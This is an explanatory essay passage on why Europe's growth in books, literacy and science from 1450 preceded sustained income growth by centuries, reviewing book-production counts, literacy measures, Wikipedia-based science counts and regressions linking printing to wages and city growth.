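# The Lag Between Europe's Growth in Knowledge and Its Growth in Income, 1450 to 1850

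## What the lag is and how it could be explained

The lag between Europe's growth in knowledge and its growth in income is the roughly 350 years between the spread of printing, from about 1450, and the sustained rise of average incomes, from around 1800. In that time Europeans learned to print books cheaply, measured air pressure, worked out the laws of motion and founded the first lasting scientific societies, but without a sustained rise in their incomes. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a Nobel Prize background paper for general readers by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, traces income in Britain and Sweden from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth. It shows almost no growth, as rises and falls more or less cancelled out. Over the past 200 years, income per person in the two countries has grown by around 1.5 per cent a year, enough to double about every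 47 years. The switch from near-zero or intermittent growth to sustained growth is called the growth takeoff.

There is no settled explanation of the takeoff. The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on it. *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, applauds the award but objects that innovation-driven growth is "not yet fully explained". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the prize, suggests that AI could speed up the accumulation of useful knowledge, but in Europe knowledge accumulated for centuries before incomes rose.

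### A short timeline

- **About 1450.** Johannes Gutenberg set up the first movable-type press in Mainz. By 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds, according to Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*.
- **1543 to 1687.** The Scientific Revolution ran, on a common dating, from Nicolaus Copernicus's book placing the sun at the centre of the planets to Isaac Newton's *Principia*.
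- **The 1660s.** Natural philosophers, as scientists then called themselves, founded the Royal Society in London in 1660. The French crown founded the Academy of Sciences in Paris in 1666.
- **The 1760s onward.** James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, Richard Arkwright the water frame and James Watt a far more efficient steam engine. Economic historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from 1760 to 1830, but Mokyr (2024), in *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*, points out that steam power, crucible steel and the smelting of iron with coke all arrived before 1750.
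- **About 1800.** English real wages, flat through most of the eighteenth century, began a sharp rise, and income per person moved onto its modern path.

The development of the steam engine illustrates the pace. *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr's Nobel lecture (2025), traces it back to Evangelista Torricelli, who discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643. Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin designed a model steam engine in 1707. The large Corliss engine followed in 1849. Papin's model came 64 years after Torricelli's discovery, and the Corliss engine came about two centuries after it.

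### The terms

Income per person is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. A country of 5 million people that produces £50 million worth of goods has an income per person of £10. No government kept national accounts in 1500, so historians estimate the figure from wages, prices, harvests and trade. They often use a stand-in, real wages, which measure what a day's pay would buy.

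Productivity is the output obtained from given amounts of land, labour and capital. A farm that harvests a tenth more wheat from the same fields, workers and ploughs has become a tenth more productive.

A country can become more productive without its people becoming richer. Economists trace the reason to Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who wrote on population in 1798. If better ploughing raises a valley's harvest, more children survive, and the population eventually grows until the larger harvest feeds each person no better than before. This process, in which higher productivity leads to more people on the same land and leaves income per person little changed, is called Malthusian absorption.

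Useful knowledge is knowledge of nature and technique that people can apply in production. *Innovation as economic history*, Nuvolari's (2026) review of Mokyr's work, repeats the example of mystics who used numerical methods on religious texts to predict the date of the Apocalypse, and whose mathematics added nothing to useful knowledge. Mokyr's use of the term extends well beyond science to include engineering, practical mathematics, industrial chemistry and the craft skill that workers learn on the job and could not easily write down.

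Mokyr divides useful knowledge into two kinds. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how nature works, such as Torricelli's finding that air has pressure. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do or make something, such as a recipe, a drawing or the instructions for building a spinning jenny. Hargreaves, who invented the jenny, was a tinkerer, and according to Econlib, an economics website, his machine did not rest on broader scientific principles.

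The boundary between prescriptive and propositional knowledge is less clear than the names suggest. In the middle of the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind recommended citrus fruit against scurvy. The instruction to eat lemons is prescriptive, but it rests on a propositional observation, that sailors who eat them recover. Lind did not know why they recovered, and nobody would identify vitamin C for well over a century. As Nuvolari explains, a technique can rest on nothing more than an observed regularity. Such a technique works, but its users have little to guide them in improving it. Mokyr attributes the takeoff largely to the growing exchange between theory and craft.

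### How long the lag lasted

The length of the lag depends on the dates chosen for its start and end. It is 350 years from Gutenberg's press to the rise in income around 1800, but only 150 if the end date is instead the start of productivity growth in England, which *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) puts at 1600. These end dates mark different things, since productivity can rise for a long time before income does.

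The starting point matters as much. Someone who thinks that organised science was the important new development will date the lag from the 1660s, which gives about 140 years to 1800. But if English productivity was already growing in 1600, neither the academies nor Newton can have started that growth. In an essay on the joint paper, Steinsson gives this as the practical reason for dating the onset of growth, since knowing when growth began helps researchers look for causes among developments of roughly the same time.

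The dates at both ends of the lag are uncertain. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, estimate that Western European book production grew by an average of around one per cent a year over thirteen centuries, so the press sped up an expansion that copyists had begun long before. Bouscasse and colleagues list several rival dates for the start of income growth. The traditional view puts it around 1800, while other economists have used urbanisation data to put it around 1500. A reconstruction of British output by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues shows slow but steady growth from 1270, when its figures begin. If this is right, growth came before the press and later sped up, and there was no standstill to explain. Yet the Academy's nearly flat line for Britain draws on the same reconstruction, so part of the disagreement over dates is about how slow a rise can be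 and still count as growth.

### Necessary and sufficient

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if its presence guarantees the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives oxygen as an example of a necessary condition for human life. Oxygen is not sufficient, since a person with plenty of air still dies without water. An example of a sufficient condition is being an elephant, which guarantees having a trunk.

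If knowledge was necessary but not sufficient for growth, no society reached sustained growth without knowledge, and some societies that had it stayed poor.

Knowledge is not sufficient for growth if some place had the knowledge but did not grow. Europe between 1450 and 1800 looks like one such place, and Scandinavia looks like another. Nuvolari recalls a 1979 study by Lars Sandberg, who called the Scandinavian countries "impoverished sophisticates" because they had very high literacy by the late eighteenth century but stayed on the margins of early industry. Literacy is not the same as useful knowledge, so this case is only suggestive. Both examples are evidence against the claim that knowledge brings growth immediately, but they are compatible with the claim that enough knowledge always brings growth eventually. So is a delay of any length, whether 350 years or a thousand. To make the second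 claim testable, its defenders have to say how much knowledge is enough, or how long the delay should last and why.

We can learn almost nothing from the lag about whether knowledge was necessary for sustained growth. We would expect a long gap between the growth of knowledge and the growth of income if knowledge were one of several required ingredients, but also if it were irrelevant and something else raised incomes from around 1800. Evidence against necessity would have to be a country that reached sustained growth without the knowledge. Such a country is hard to find, because the first takeoff happened only once and every later one could borrow from it. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron came closest to providing such evidence. Fishlow (2003) reviews his work and identifies its central idea as substitution, in which countries that industrialised late found replacements, including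 state intervention, for things that economists had taken to be prerequisites. That should make us wary of declaring a factor indispensable because Britain had it. But the latecomers could use techniques that others had already worked out, so they show only that a country need not produce the knowledge itself, not that it can grow without it.

Evidence that new knowledge was necessary for income growth has to come from something other than the timing. One source is the history of particular inventions. The steam engine drew on the discovery of atmospheric pressure, so some theory plausibly had to come first. The cotton machines suggest the opposite, since Nuvolari quotes the historian Donald Cardwell's remark that nothing in them would have puzzled Archimedes. The other source is Mokyr's argument that growth from trade and specialisation runs into diminishing returns, so it would have slowed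 and eventually stopped without a continuing supply of new knowledge. This is a strong argument, but it rests on economic theory and no one can test it directly.

The claim that growth through better technique requires useful knowledge is true by definition if "useful knowledge" includes every improvement in technique. The claim is informative only if the term means something narrower, such as printed books, scientific theory or the skill of instrument makers. Each of these needs its own test, and the spinning jenny suggests that scientific theory, at least, was not necessary for every important machine.

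The connection between book production and economic growth could also run in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a reason why something is so from a reason for thinking that it is so. In its example, a seminar may be good because Solange attends and always contributes well, or Solange may attend because she has a knack for picking good seminars. Similarly, books may have made Europe more productive, or a society that was already becoming more commercial and literate may have bought more books. Buringh and van Zanden attribute the rise in book production after the mid-fifteenth century to cheaper books and higher literacy, so readers' demand was part of the cause.

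Writers on the takeoff apply the phrase "necessary but not sufficient" to different things. *History shows importance of strong foundations as AI booms* (2025), a University of Glasgow commentary on the Nobel prize, uses it for the change in European attitudes to science. Mokyr uses almost the same words for Britain's institutions, such as its Parliament, its poor relief and its apprenticeship system. The philosopher J. L. Mackie offered a looser pattern that may fit history better. He argued that a cause is typically an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together produce the effect, though a different set might also have produced it. In this sense, knowledge could have been indispensable to Britain's route to sustained growth even if another route existed.

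### Five candidate explanations

1. Historians have mismeasured income, which really began to rise well before 1800, and the lag is shorter than it looks.
2. The new books held little useful knowledge, since a large share of early print, as Dittmar notes, was religious.
3. Technique improved and output rose, but population grew as well and absorbed the gains.
4. Knowledge had to pass a threshold, a critical level below which it builds up with little effect on income.
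5. Another ingredient was missing, such as craftsmen able to build what inventors designed, prices that made machines worth buying, or institutions that rewarded innovation.

Blaise Pascal's calculating machine of the 1640s is a good example of an invention with a missing ingredient. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, counts it among designs that were sound in concept but nobody could scale up, because the workmanship and materials of the time were not good enough.

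Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they have different implications for whether more knowledge is enough to raise income per person. If historians have mismeasured income, the main evidence that it isn't enough is unreliable. If the books held little useful knowledge, Europe before 1800 was not a fair test. If population growth absorbed the gains, as in the Malthusian explanation, knowledge could have been enough to raise total output but not income per person. If knowledge raises income only above some threshold, it is enough once there is enough of it. If another ingredient was missing, more knowledge alone would not have helped.

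Productivity figures can distinguish some of these explanations. The absorption explanation requires productivity to have risen while income stayed flat, whereas an unreached threshold or a missing ingredient would have kept both flat.

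## Counting books, readers and scientists from 1450 to 1800

Nobody in early modern Europe measured the growth of knowledge, so historians count traces of it, such as books, signatures on marriage registers and biographies of scientists. These are only indirect measures. A count of books, for example, does not show what was in them.

### How to count lost books

Lost manuscripts usually leave nothing to count, so Buringh, in *Medieval manuscript production in the Latin West*, estimated production from the manuscripts that survive. Buringh used a sample from a large library to estimate how many survive from each century in eleven regions, then used separate evidence on loss rates to estimate how many scribes had made. For example, 1,000 surviving manuscripts would imply that scribes made about 20,000 if one in twenty survived, but only 10,000 if one in ten did, so an error in the loss rate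 causes an error in the total.

The joint article with van Zanden also corrects for regions and periods with too many or too few manuscripts in the sample. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*, a case study of whether the printing press caused a sudden jump, calls the manuscript estimates "extremely non-robust" because they depend on so many corrections.

Printed books are easier to count, because an edition leaves a trace if even one copy survives. Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books* estimates that European printers made 17 million copies before 1501, of which 520,000 remain. Although 97 per cent of the copies have been lost, at most 5 per cent of the editions have. Buringh and van Zanden could therefore count editions in library catalogues and multiply them by the typical print run. As Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* explains,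 they counted a new edition of the Bible as a new title but ignored reprints of exactly the same text. Only works of more than 49 pages counted as books, and shorter ones were classed as pamphlets.

The two historians had to make rough assumptions about print runs. They assumed that the average run rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 by 1500, and then more slowly to 1,000 by 1800. These numbers are deliberately cautious, since some bibles, prayer books and school books ran to more than 100,000 copies. They also made no allowance for lost editions, so their totals are lower bounds. Their total for the fifteenth century is 12.6 million printed books, about a quarter below the Bibliopolis figure, though part of the gap may be because they left out pamphlets.

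The assumed print runs also affect the growth rate of total output. A doubling of the average run between 1500 and 1800 adds about 0.2 percentage points a year, regardless of how the number of editions changed.

### The totals by century

The table gives Buringh and van Zanden's totals, rounded. They come from the data behind *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800*, a chart on Vikidia, a children's encyclopedia. The totals for printed books leave out Russia and the part of south-eastern Europe under Ottoman rule. The last column, calculated from the totals, compares each century with the one before.

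| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | – | – |
| 7th | 11,000 | – | −0.2% |
| 8th | 44,000 | – | 1.4% |
| 9th | 202,000 | – | 1.5% |
| 10th | 136,000 | – | −0.4% |
| 11th | 212,000 | – | 0.4% |
| 12th | 769,000 | – | 1.3% |
| 13th | 1.8 million | – | 0.8% |
| 14th | 2.7 million | – | 0.4% |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million | 1.9% |
| 16th | not counted | 217 million | 2.5% |
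| 17th | not counted | 532 million | 0.9% |
| 18th | not counted | 984 million | 0.6% |

Book output grew by an average of 0.94 per cent a year from the sixth century to the eighteenth, though it fell in the seventh and tenth centuries. Monasteries were the main source of demand early on, and universities and lay readers took over later in the Middle Ages. Scribes made nearly twice as many manuscripts in the fifteenth century as in the fourteenth, despite competition from printers in the last few decades, so demand was probably already rising when Gutenberg set up his press.

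Printing then greatly increased output. Our World in Data quotes Buringh and van Zanden as saying that Western Europe produced some 3 million books in 1550, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. That figure looks a little high beside their total for the sixteenth century, which averages 2.2 million books a year. Even at that lower rate, printers would have matched the fourteenth century's manuscript output in about fifteen months.

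The jump did not lead to permanently faster growth. AI Impacts calculates that book output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it, but the second figure includes the first decades of print, when output was rising from almost nothing. From the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, output doubled about every 92 years. It grew more slowly in the eighteenth century, just before the economic takeoff, than it had in the twelfth.

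A slower growth rate can still mean a larger increase. Printers made about 450 million more books in the eighteenth century than in the seventeenth, an increase twice as large as the entire output of the sixteenth. The figures therefore show a slowdown before 1800 if the growth of income depends on how fast knowledge is growing, but a speedup if it depends on how much knowledge people already have.

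### From two totals to a growth rate per head

The totals for the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, 217.4 million and 983.9 million books, show how the calculation works. Each covers a hundred years, so we can date them to the middle of their centuries, 1550 and 1750. Output rose by a factor of 983.9 / 217.4 = 4.52 over 200 years. The annual growth rate is the rate that gives this factor when it compounds 200 times:

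4.52^(1/200) − 1 = 0.0076, or 0.76 per cent a year.

The rate per head also requires the growth of population. Suppose that the population of the same area rose from 60 million to 100 million, or by a factor of 1.67. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.) Books per head then rose by a factor of 4.52 / 1.67 = 2.71:

2.71^(1/200) − 1 = 0.0050, or 0.5 per cent a year.

On these assumptions, printers' annual output rose from 36 to 98 books per thousand people. About a third of the growth in output only kept pace with population growth. If the population had doubled instead, books per head would have grown by 0.4 per cent a year, so the result is not very sensitive to the assumed population growth.

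### Which countries printed most

*Book Production and the Onset of Modern Economic Growth* (Baten and van Zanden, 2008) compares eight countries by the number of editions, rather than copies, published per million inhabitants. Belgium and Italy led in the fifteenth century, and the Netherlands and Great Britain overtook them around 1600. In the second half of the eighteenth century, the Netherlands published 538 editions a year per million people, Sweden 219 and Britain 198. Germany, where European printing began, stayed in the middle. Belgium fell back sharply in the eighteenth century, and Spain ranked last.

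Japan published almost 7 titles per million people, China about 3, and India and Indonesia almost none. All four were far below Western Europe, but output varied widely within Europe, and Russia published fewer titles per head than Japan.

Sweden rose the furthest, from the bottom of the eight countries to level with Britain. It was still one of the poorest of them, which fits Sandberg's description of the Scandinavians as impoverished sophisticates.

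A country that printed for export could score highly on these national figures without its own people reading more, so Baten and van Zanden also estimated how many books each country consumed. National averages can also hide a very active region. Buringh and van Zanden point out that northern Italy, or northern France including Paris, would rank much higher if historians could separate them from the rest of the country.

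### Cheaper books

Book prices had fallen by two-thirds by 1500, and they continued to fall. AI Impacts cites an estimate that real prices in the Netherlands fell roughly fivefold between 1460 and 1550. For England, the economic historian Gregory Clark divided the wages of building craftsmen by the price of a standard book and found that this ratio rose twentyfold in the first 200 years of printing. Clark treats the ratio as a measure of productivity, because labour was the main cost of both copying and printing.

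Clark estimates that a medieval copyist wrote 3,000 words a day, so a 60,000-word book took twenty working days. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence charged three florins for 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's *Dialogues*, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy. This comparison, made by the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein and reported by Our World in Data, implies that the cost per copy fell by a factor of 341. That is a far larger fall than any of the price series show, but it reflects charges for duplicating one text, not what readers paid for a finished book.

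Printers also made more copies of each edition. Our World in Data reproduces a chart from a later paper by Dittmar that shows the average print run rising between 1450 and 1600. Longer runs made books cheaper still, because printers could spread the work of setting type over more copies.

The evidence on English book prices before the press is poor. Clark found only 32 prices from before 1450, for manuscripts that varied widely in size and quality. They suggest an earlier fall in prices around 1350, a century before Gutenberg. The economist Timothy Irwin attributes this fall to the spread of paper-making. AI Impacts considers the data too weak to show whether the press changed an older trend or continued it.

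### Counting readers

Historians usually measure literacy by the share of people who could sign their names on a marriage register, a will or a contract. Baten and van Zanden put average literacy in Western Europe at slightly under 10 per cent in 1500 and about a third in 1800. It rose much more in Great Britain, the Low Countries, Scandinavia and northern Germany than in the south and east.

Signatures are not always a clear measure of literacy. Almost everyone in Sweden signed the marriage register by the end of the eighteenth century, but the economic historian Jaime Reis estimates that only 20 to 25 per cent of Swedes could both read and write. Another estimate puts the share who could read at nearly 100 per cent. Sweden was either almost fully literate or less literate than the European average, depending on the definition.

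Records of ordinary peasants and craftsmen who came before the Spanish Inquisition suggest that they were as literate as their English counterparts, and tax registers from Santiago and wills from Madrid also point to high literacy. Yet Spanish book production per head hardly grew between the early sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. Baten and van Zanden conclude that basic literacy was spreading in Spain while more advanced skills were not. Their explanation is plausible, but they assume that book production measures advanced skills, an assumption the Spanish evidence might have led them to question.

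Our World in Data distributes a widely used series of European literacy from 1451 to 1800. Buringh and van Zanden derived it from book consumption per head, book prices and an assumed elasticity of demand of 1.4, rather than from signatures. The elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent, and they took its value from modern economic research. Suppose that books per head rise tenfold while the price halves. With an elasticity of 1.4, the lower price alone leads each reader to buy 2.6 times as many books, so the share of people who read must have risen 3.8-fold. With an elasticity of 1, the same figures would imply a fivefold rise.

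Because the literacy series is based partly on the book counts, it is not independent evidence that literacy grew along with book production.

A better check compares books per head with literacy rates that the economic historian Robert Allen compiled for around 1500 and 1800. In an earlier draft of their article, Baten and van Zanden report that the two had a correlation of 0.80 across countries in 1750–99, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.73 across all periods. The figure for all periods is less informative than it looks, because they filled in literacy between Allen's dates with straight lines, and two series that both rise over time will usually correlate. The 1750–99 figure compares actual estimates, but for eight countries at most.

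Numeracy is a measure of knowledge that does not depend on books. People who do not know their exact age tend to give a round number, such as 40 or 45, and demographers call the resulting surplus "age heaping". If everyone knew their age, about 20 per cent of adults would report one ending in 0 or 5. If 40 per cent do, many of them are guessing. Brian A'Hearn, Joerg Baten and Dorothee Crayen proposed age heaping as a measure of skill in *Quantifying Quantitative Literacy* (2009). However, it captures only a very basic skill and does not show whether people could do technical work such as designing a pump.

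### Counting scientists

In *Quantifying the scientific revolution* (2023), De Courson, Thouzeau and Baumard used Wikipedia to estimate the scientific output of European countries between 1300 and 1850. They collected the pages of 6,620 mathematicians, astronomers, physicists, chemists, naturalists and other scientists. They estimated each person's contribution from the length of the page, the number of languages it appears in and the number of other pages that link to it. They then added up the scores for each country and divided the total by its population.

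Scientific output per head rose at a fairly steady rate throughout the period, except for a slump between about 1690 and 1730. Growth did not speed up in the seventeenth century, the age of Galileo and Newton. The paper suggests that discoveries had been accumulating for centuries, and that seventeenth-century scholars were the first to realise how much more they knew than anyone before them.

Italy, Germany, Britain and France together account for more than 80 per cent of the total. Adjusting for population changes the ranking, because in 1650 France had 16 million people and England only 3 million. The Netherlands led in output per head in the seventeenth century and England in the eighteenth, while Italy had been falling behind since the early 1600s.

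De Courson and colleagues tested whether several biases in Wikipedia, an odd source for the history of science, affected their results. Because English speakers write a large share of it, the researchers combined the English, French and German editions, then repeated the analysis without the English one. They also removed people such as Goethe, who did some science but have long pages for other reasons. Neither change affected the results much. The patterns were also similar for the top tenth of scientists and the other nine-tenths.

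These checks do not correct for hindsight. The scores reflect what present-day editors find important, and editors can write only about people whose lives left records. Records from 1750 are much fuller than those from 1350, so some of the steady rise may reflect better records rather than more science. This bias matters less for comparisons between countries at the same date.

In *How the medium shapes the message*, Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017) counted births of famous people relative to world population, defining the famous as those with pages in more than 15 language editions of Wikipedia. The rate was flat for about 1,500 years, then jumped by more than 50 per cent with the arrival of printing. A smaller set of biographies from printed encyclopedias showed the same pattern. There was no such jump for political and religious leaders, so the new famous people were mostly artists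 and scientists.

One test of whether printing was the cause uses each city's distance from Mainz. Printers spread outwards from Mainz, Gutenberg's city, so nearby towns tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their own talent. Towns that got a press by 1500 because they were close to Mainz produced more famous scientists and artists, but not clearly more political leaders. The test assumes that being near Mainz affected a town's scientists only through printing. This is hard to verify because nearby towns may also have shared trade routes or other advantages.

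The two studies are less contradictory than they appear. De Courson and colleagues started in 1300, included thousands of obscure scientists and divided by European populations, while Jara-Figueroa and colleagues looked only at very famous people, in all fields, over a much longer period. Printing may also have changed who became famous. A mathematician whose work appeared in 500 copies had a better chance of being remembered than an equally good one who left two manuscripts. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues themselves describe their result as a change in the historical record.

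### Where the counts agree

Books, literacy and scientific output per head all rose substantially between 1450 and 1800. The lead in both books and science also moved from Italy to the Netherlands and Britain. This shared shift in location is more impressive than the shared growth, because the book counts come from library catalogues and the science counts from biographies, and the two sources could have shown different countries in the lead.

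Neither book production nor scientific output per head surged just before 1800. Book production was growing more slowly in the eighteenth century than in the sixteenth, and scientific output per head was returning to its old pace after a slump. If income did accelerate around 1800, a sudden increase in the quantity of books or science cannot have triggered it. Steady growth could still explain the timing if books or science had to pass some threshold before income accelerated. A change in the kind of knowledge that people were producing could also explain it.

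## Whether printed books measure useful knowledge

A hymn book adds as much to a count of books as a treatise on pumps does. How well book output measures useful knowledge therefore depends on what printers published and whether owners used the books in their work.

### What the books were about

Queiró (2018), in *Knowledge and Growth*, collected 5.5 million records of books printed in ten Western European countries between 1450 and 1800. The records come from WorldCat, a catalogue shared by more than 72,000 libraries. Only 12 per cent of them have a subject code, so Queiró scaled up the counts of coded records for each country and year to account for the rest.

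In the first decade of printing, up to 80 per cent of books were religious. From the late fifteenth century to the middle of the seventeenth the share was about 35 per cent, except in the 1520s, when the Reformation raised it to 80 per cent again. By 1800 it had fallen below 10 per cent. Books on history and current events, and on law, business and social science, made up much of the difference. Science, medicine, technology and agriculture together grew from about 5 per cent of books in the fifteenth century to about 12 per cent in the late eighteenth. The number of books on these subjects therefore grew faster than the number of books overall, by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year.

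The number of books on science and medicine grew from the sixteenth century, but the number on technology and agriculture began to grow rapidly only after 1750.

In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2026), Koschnick sorted 285,985 titles printed between 1600 and 1800, either in England or in English elsewhere. Of these, 4,796 belong to theoretical fields (applied physics, astronomy, chemistry, mathematics and encyclopedias) and 4,251 to practical ones (navigation, scientific instruments, farming and the trades). Together they make up 3.2 per cent of the titles. These counts come from the appendix, while the main text gives 6,266 titles for theory and 4,784 for practice. The two totals in the main text look swapped, because the larger one fits the practical fields if it includes about 2,000 patents, which Koschnick also counted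 as practical knowledge.

Koschnick left out medicine and the life sciences, which is one reason the English share is so much lower than Queiró's 12 per cent. The timing is similar in both sources. English printers published very few of these titles before 1650. The number grew slowly after 1700 and much faster from the middle of the eighteenth century.

The lag looks much shorter if we measure it from these dates. Technical books took off around 1750, only 50 years before income accelerated around 1800. English scientific titles first appeared in substantial numbers around 1650, which makes the lag 150 years. If we count books on science and medicine across Western Europe, the lag is still two or three centuries.

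The 50-year figure is somewhat doubtful. Technical books may have multiplied after 1750 because industry was already growing and more people wanted to read about canals and engines, which would make the books partly a result of the takeoff. Much technical knowledge was also never printed. Every press depended on cast metal type, but printers kept the craft of casting it nearly secret for almost a century. Dittmar dates the earliest known published account to 1540.

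### Books and wages across countries

Even a crude count of books could predict growth, if countries that printed more books of every kind also printed more useful ones. Baten and van Zanden tested whether it did for their eight countries between 1450 and 1849. They asked whether real wages rose more, or fell less, in the half-century after a country had printed more books per head. A simplified version of their equation is:

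change in real wage = 0.32 × ln(earlier books per head) − 0.67 × earlier real wage + controls

The controls include land per farm worker, intercontinental trade, limits on a ruler's power to seize property, the Thirty Years' War and the century. Each country also has its own constant, so the equation compares each country with itself at other times. A permanent advantage, such as a good coastline, therefore cannot produce the result.

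A country that printed about 3.7 times as many books per head as another had a predicted wage change 0.42 higher, a little over half of the typical variation in the sample. If books made no difference, an estimate this large would occur by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. The estimate hardly changes when Baten and van Zanden use the books each country bought instead of those it printed. Limits on rulers were also associated with better wages, while intercontinental trade made no clear difference.

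The units of the wage variable are unclear. In the draft of the article, Baten and van Zanden describe it as a logarithm, but their summary table lists values from 2.5 to 8.0. If those were logarithms, the highest wage would be more than 200 times the lowest. The values are probably plain index values, so it is safer to compare the size of the effect with the variation in the sample than to convert it into a percentage.

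Real wages fell in most of Europe as population grew, so the average wage change in the sample was negative. By the early eighteenth century, wages had returned to their late medieval level only in Britain and the Netherlands. Books therefore mostly predicted smaller falls in wages rather than sustained growth.

Wages could also affect book output, so Baten and van Zanden used instruments, which are variables that are related to the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through it. Their instruments were book output half a century earlier and estimates of literacy. The effect of books rose to 0.52, or to 0.45 when they included limits on rulers, though the second figure is less certain.

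Neither instrument is convincing. Literacy could raise wages directly, for example by helping people keep accounts, and an old commercial tradition could have raised both early book output and later wages. Baten and van Zanden checked that their two instruments gave compatible results, but two instruments with the same flaw would pass that check. Dittmar adds that the national wage figures are simulated and that growth varied widely between cities in the same country.

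### From eighteenth-century books to nineteenth-century growth

Baten and van Zanden also asked whether book output between 1750 and 1800 could predict the growth of income per person between 1820 and 1913. They added countries outside Western Europe and fitted this line:

growth per year = 0.48% + 0.13% × ln(editions per million people)

The line accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. The last column of the table applies the line to six of the countries.

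| Country | Editions a year per million people, 1750–1800 | Predicted growth per year, 1820–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 538 | 1.30% |
| Sweden | 219 | 1.18% |
| Britain | 198 | 1.17% |
| United States | 141 | 1.12% |
| Japan | almost 7 | 0.73% |
| China | about 3 | 0.62% |

Because the line uses logarithms, doubling book output adds only 0.09 percentage points to predicted yearly growth. Most of the predicted differences in growth are therefore between the West and Asia, and Baten and van Zanden acknowledge that the wide variation within Europe hardly affects the result. But Western and Asian countries differed in many other ways, including who governed them, and several of those differences would have predicted growth about as well.

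Baten and van Zanden conclude that Japan's education alone was enough to make it modernise successfully. One country is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since Japan printed only about twice as many titles per head as China and differed from India and Indonesia in much more than schooling.

Sweden, one of Sandberg's impoverished sophisticates, was late to industrialise. It fits the line for the nineteenth century, but its books would have been a poor guide to its income in 1800. One interpretation is that Swedes could use their skills fully only once there were foreign machines to copy. On that view, their knowledge was useful but not sufficient. Another is that the count overstates Sweden's useful knowledge. Queiró, who had many more records and divided by urban population, found Sweden among the leaders by the end of the eighteenth century but not outstanding. Many Swedes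 could also read but not write, as we would expect if they had learned mainly to read religious books.

### Cities with early presses

Dittmar compared cities instead of using national averages. Cities that had a press before 1500 grew 60 per cent faster over the following century than otherwise similar cities. If a city without a press grew by 30 per cent, a similar one with a press would have grown by 48 per cent. The printing cities had not been growing faster before they got their presses.

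Printers might still have picked cities that were about to boom. Dittmar therefore used distance from Mainz as an instrument, as Jara-Figueroa and colleagues later did in their study of famous people. The estimated effect of the press was again very large. Distance from Mainz did not predict how fast cities grew before printing. This is good evidence against a long-standing advantage for cities near Mainz, but weaker evidence against one that arose after 1500, for example from a shift in trade towards the North Sea.

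The benefits stayed local partly because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Transporting and insuring 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Printers often found it cheaper to reprint a book than to import it. Printers' workshops also brought scholars, merchants and mechanics together, and these meetings were of little use to people who lived elsewhere.

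A larger city is not necessarily richer, let alone part of a richer country. More people died in early modern cities than were born there, so cities grew by attracting migrants. A printing city's extra residents could therefore have been drawn from other places, whose populations shrank as a result. Dittmar notes that economists had found no effect of the press on productivity or income per person for whole economies, and the city results do not overturn that. They show that printing could, within decades, change where people wanted to live, but not whether it made Europeans richer on average.

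### Manuals for merchants

Most of the growth advantage belonged to ports with presses, which Dittmar attributes to printers selling books that were especially useful to merchants. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people planning a career in trade. Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494. Printers issued hundreds of such manuals between 1480 and 1550, which taught readers to convert currencies and divide profits. Some contained tables for interest, tariffs and transport costs.

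Dittmar and Seabold's *New media and competition* examines what cities printed between 1454 and 1600. Cities that printed more works on business education grew faster. Competition between printers predicted what they published, and Dittmar and Seabold checked this relationship using printers' deaths, which changed the amount of competition. Protestant books were also associated with changes in city institutions, so some of the effect of an early press on growth may have come through religion and politics rather than commercial skill.

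Merchants' manuals are the clearest case of useful knowledge in early print, and they appeared three centuries before the takeoff. But they taught trade rather than manufacturing. Dittmar thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, which mostly travelled with skilled workers. Print could therefore have affected commerce early and industry much later.

### What people in Württemberg owned

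In *Economically relevant human capital or multi-purpose consumption good?* (2022), Ogilvie, Edwards and Küpker studied book ownership among more than 5,000 people between 1610 and 1900 in the small town of Wildberg and the village of Auingen, in the German territory of Württemberg. The law there required officials to list everything a couple owned when they married, including books too tattered to have any value. The bride and groom then signed the list if they could, so the records show both book ownership and the ability to write.

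By the eighteenth century, 87 per cent of people in Württemberg owned at least one book when they first married, though the average was only about two. By the nineteenth century, almost everyone could sign their names. Württemberg nevertheless remained poor, even by German standards. Its guilds regulated crafts until 1862, its first factories appeared in the 1830s, and its industry grew quickly only after the middle of the century.

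Religious works made up 91 per cent of the books in the town and 96 per cent in the village. Ogilvie and colleagues found similar averages across dozens of studies of other communities, with 92 per cent for towns and 93 per cent for villages. Among wage-earners in Paris, the religious share rose from 87 per cent in 1700 to 91 per cent in 1780.

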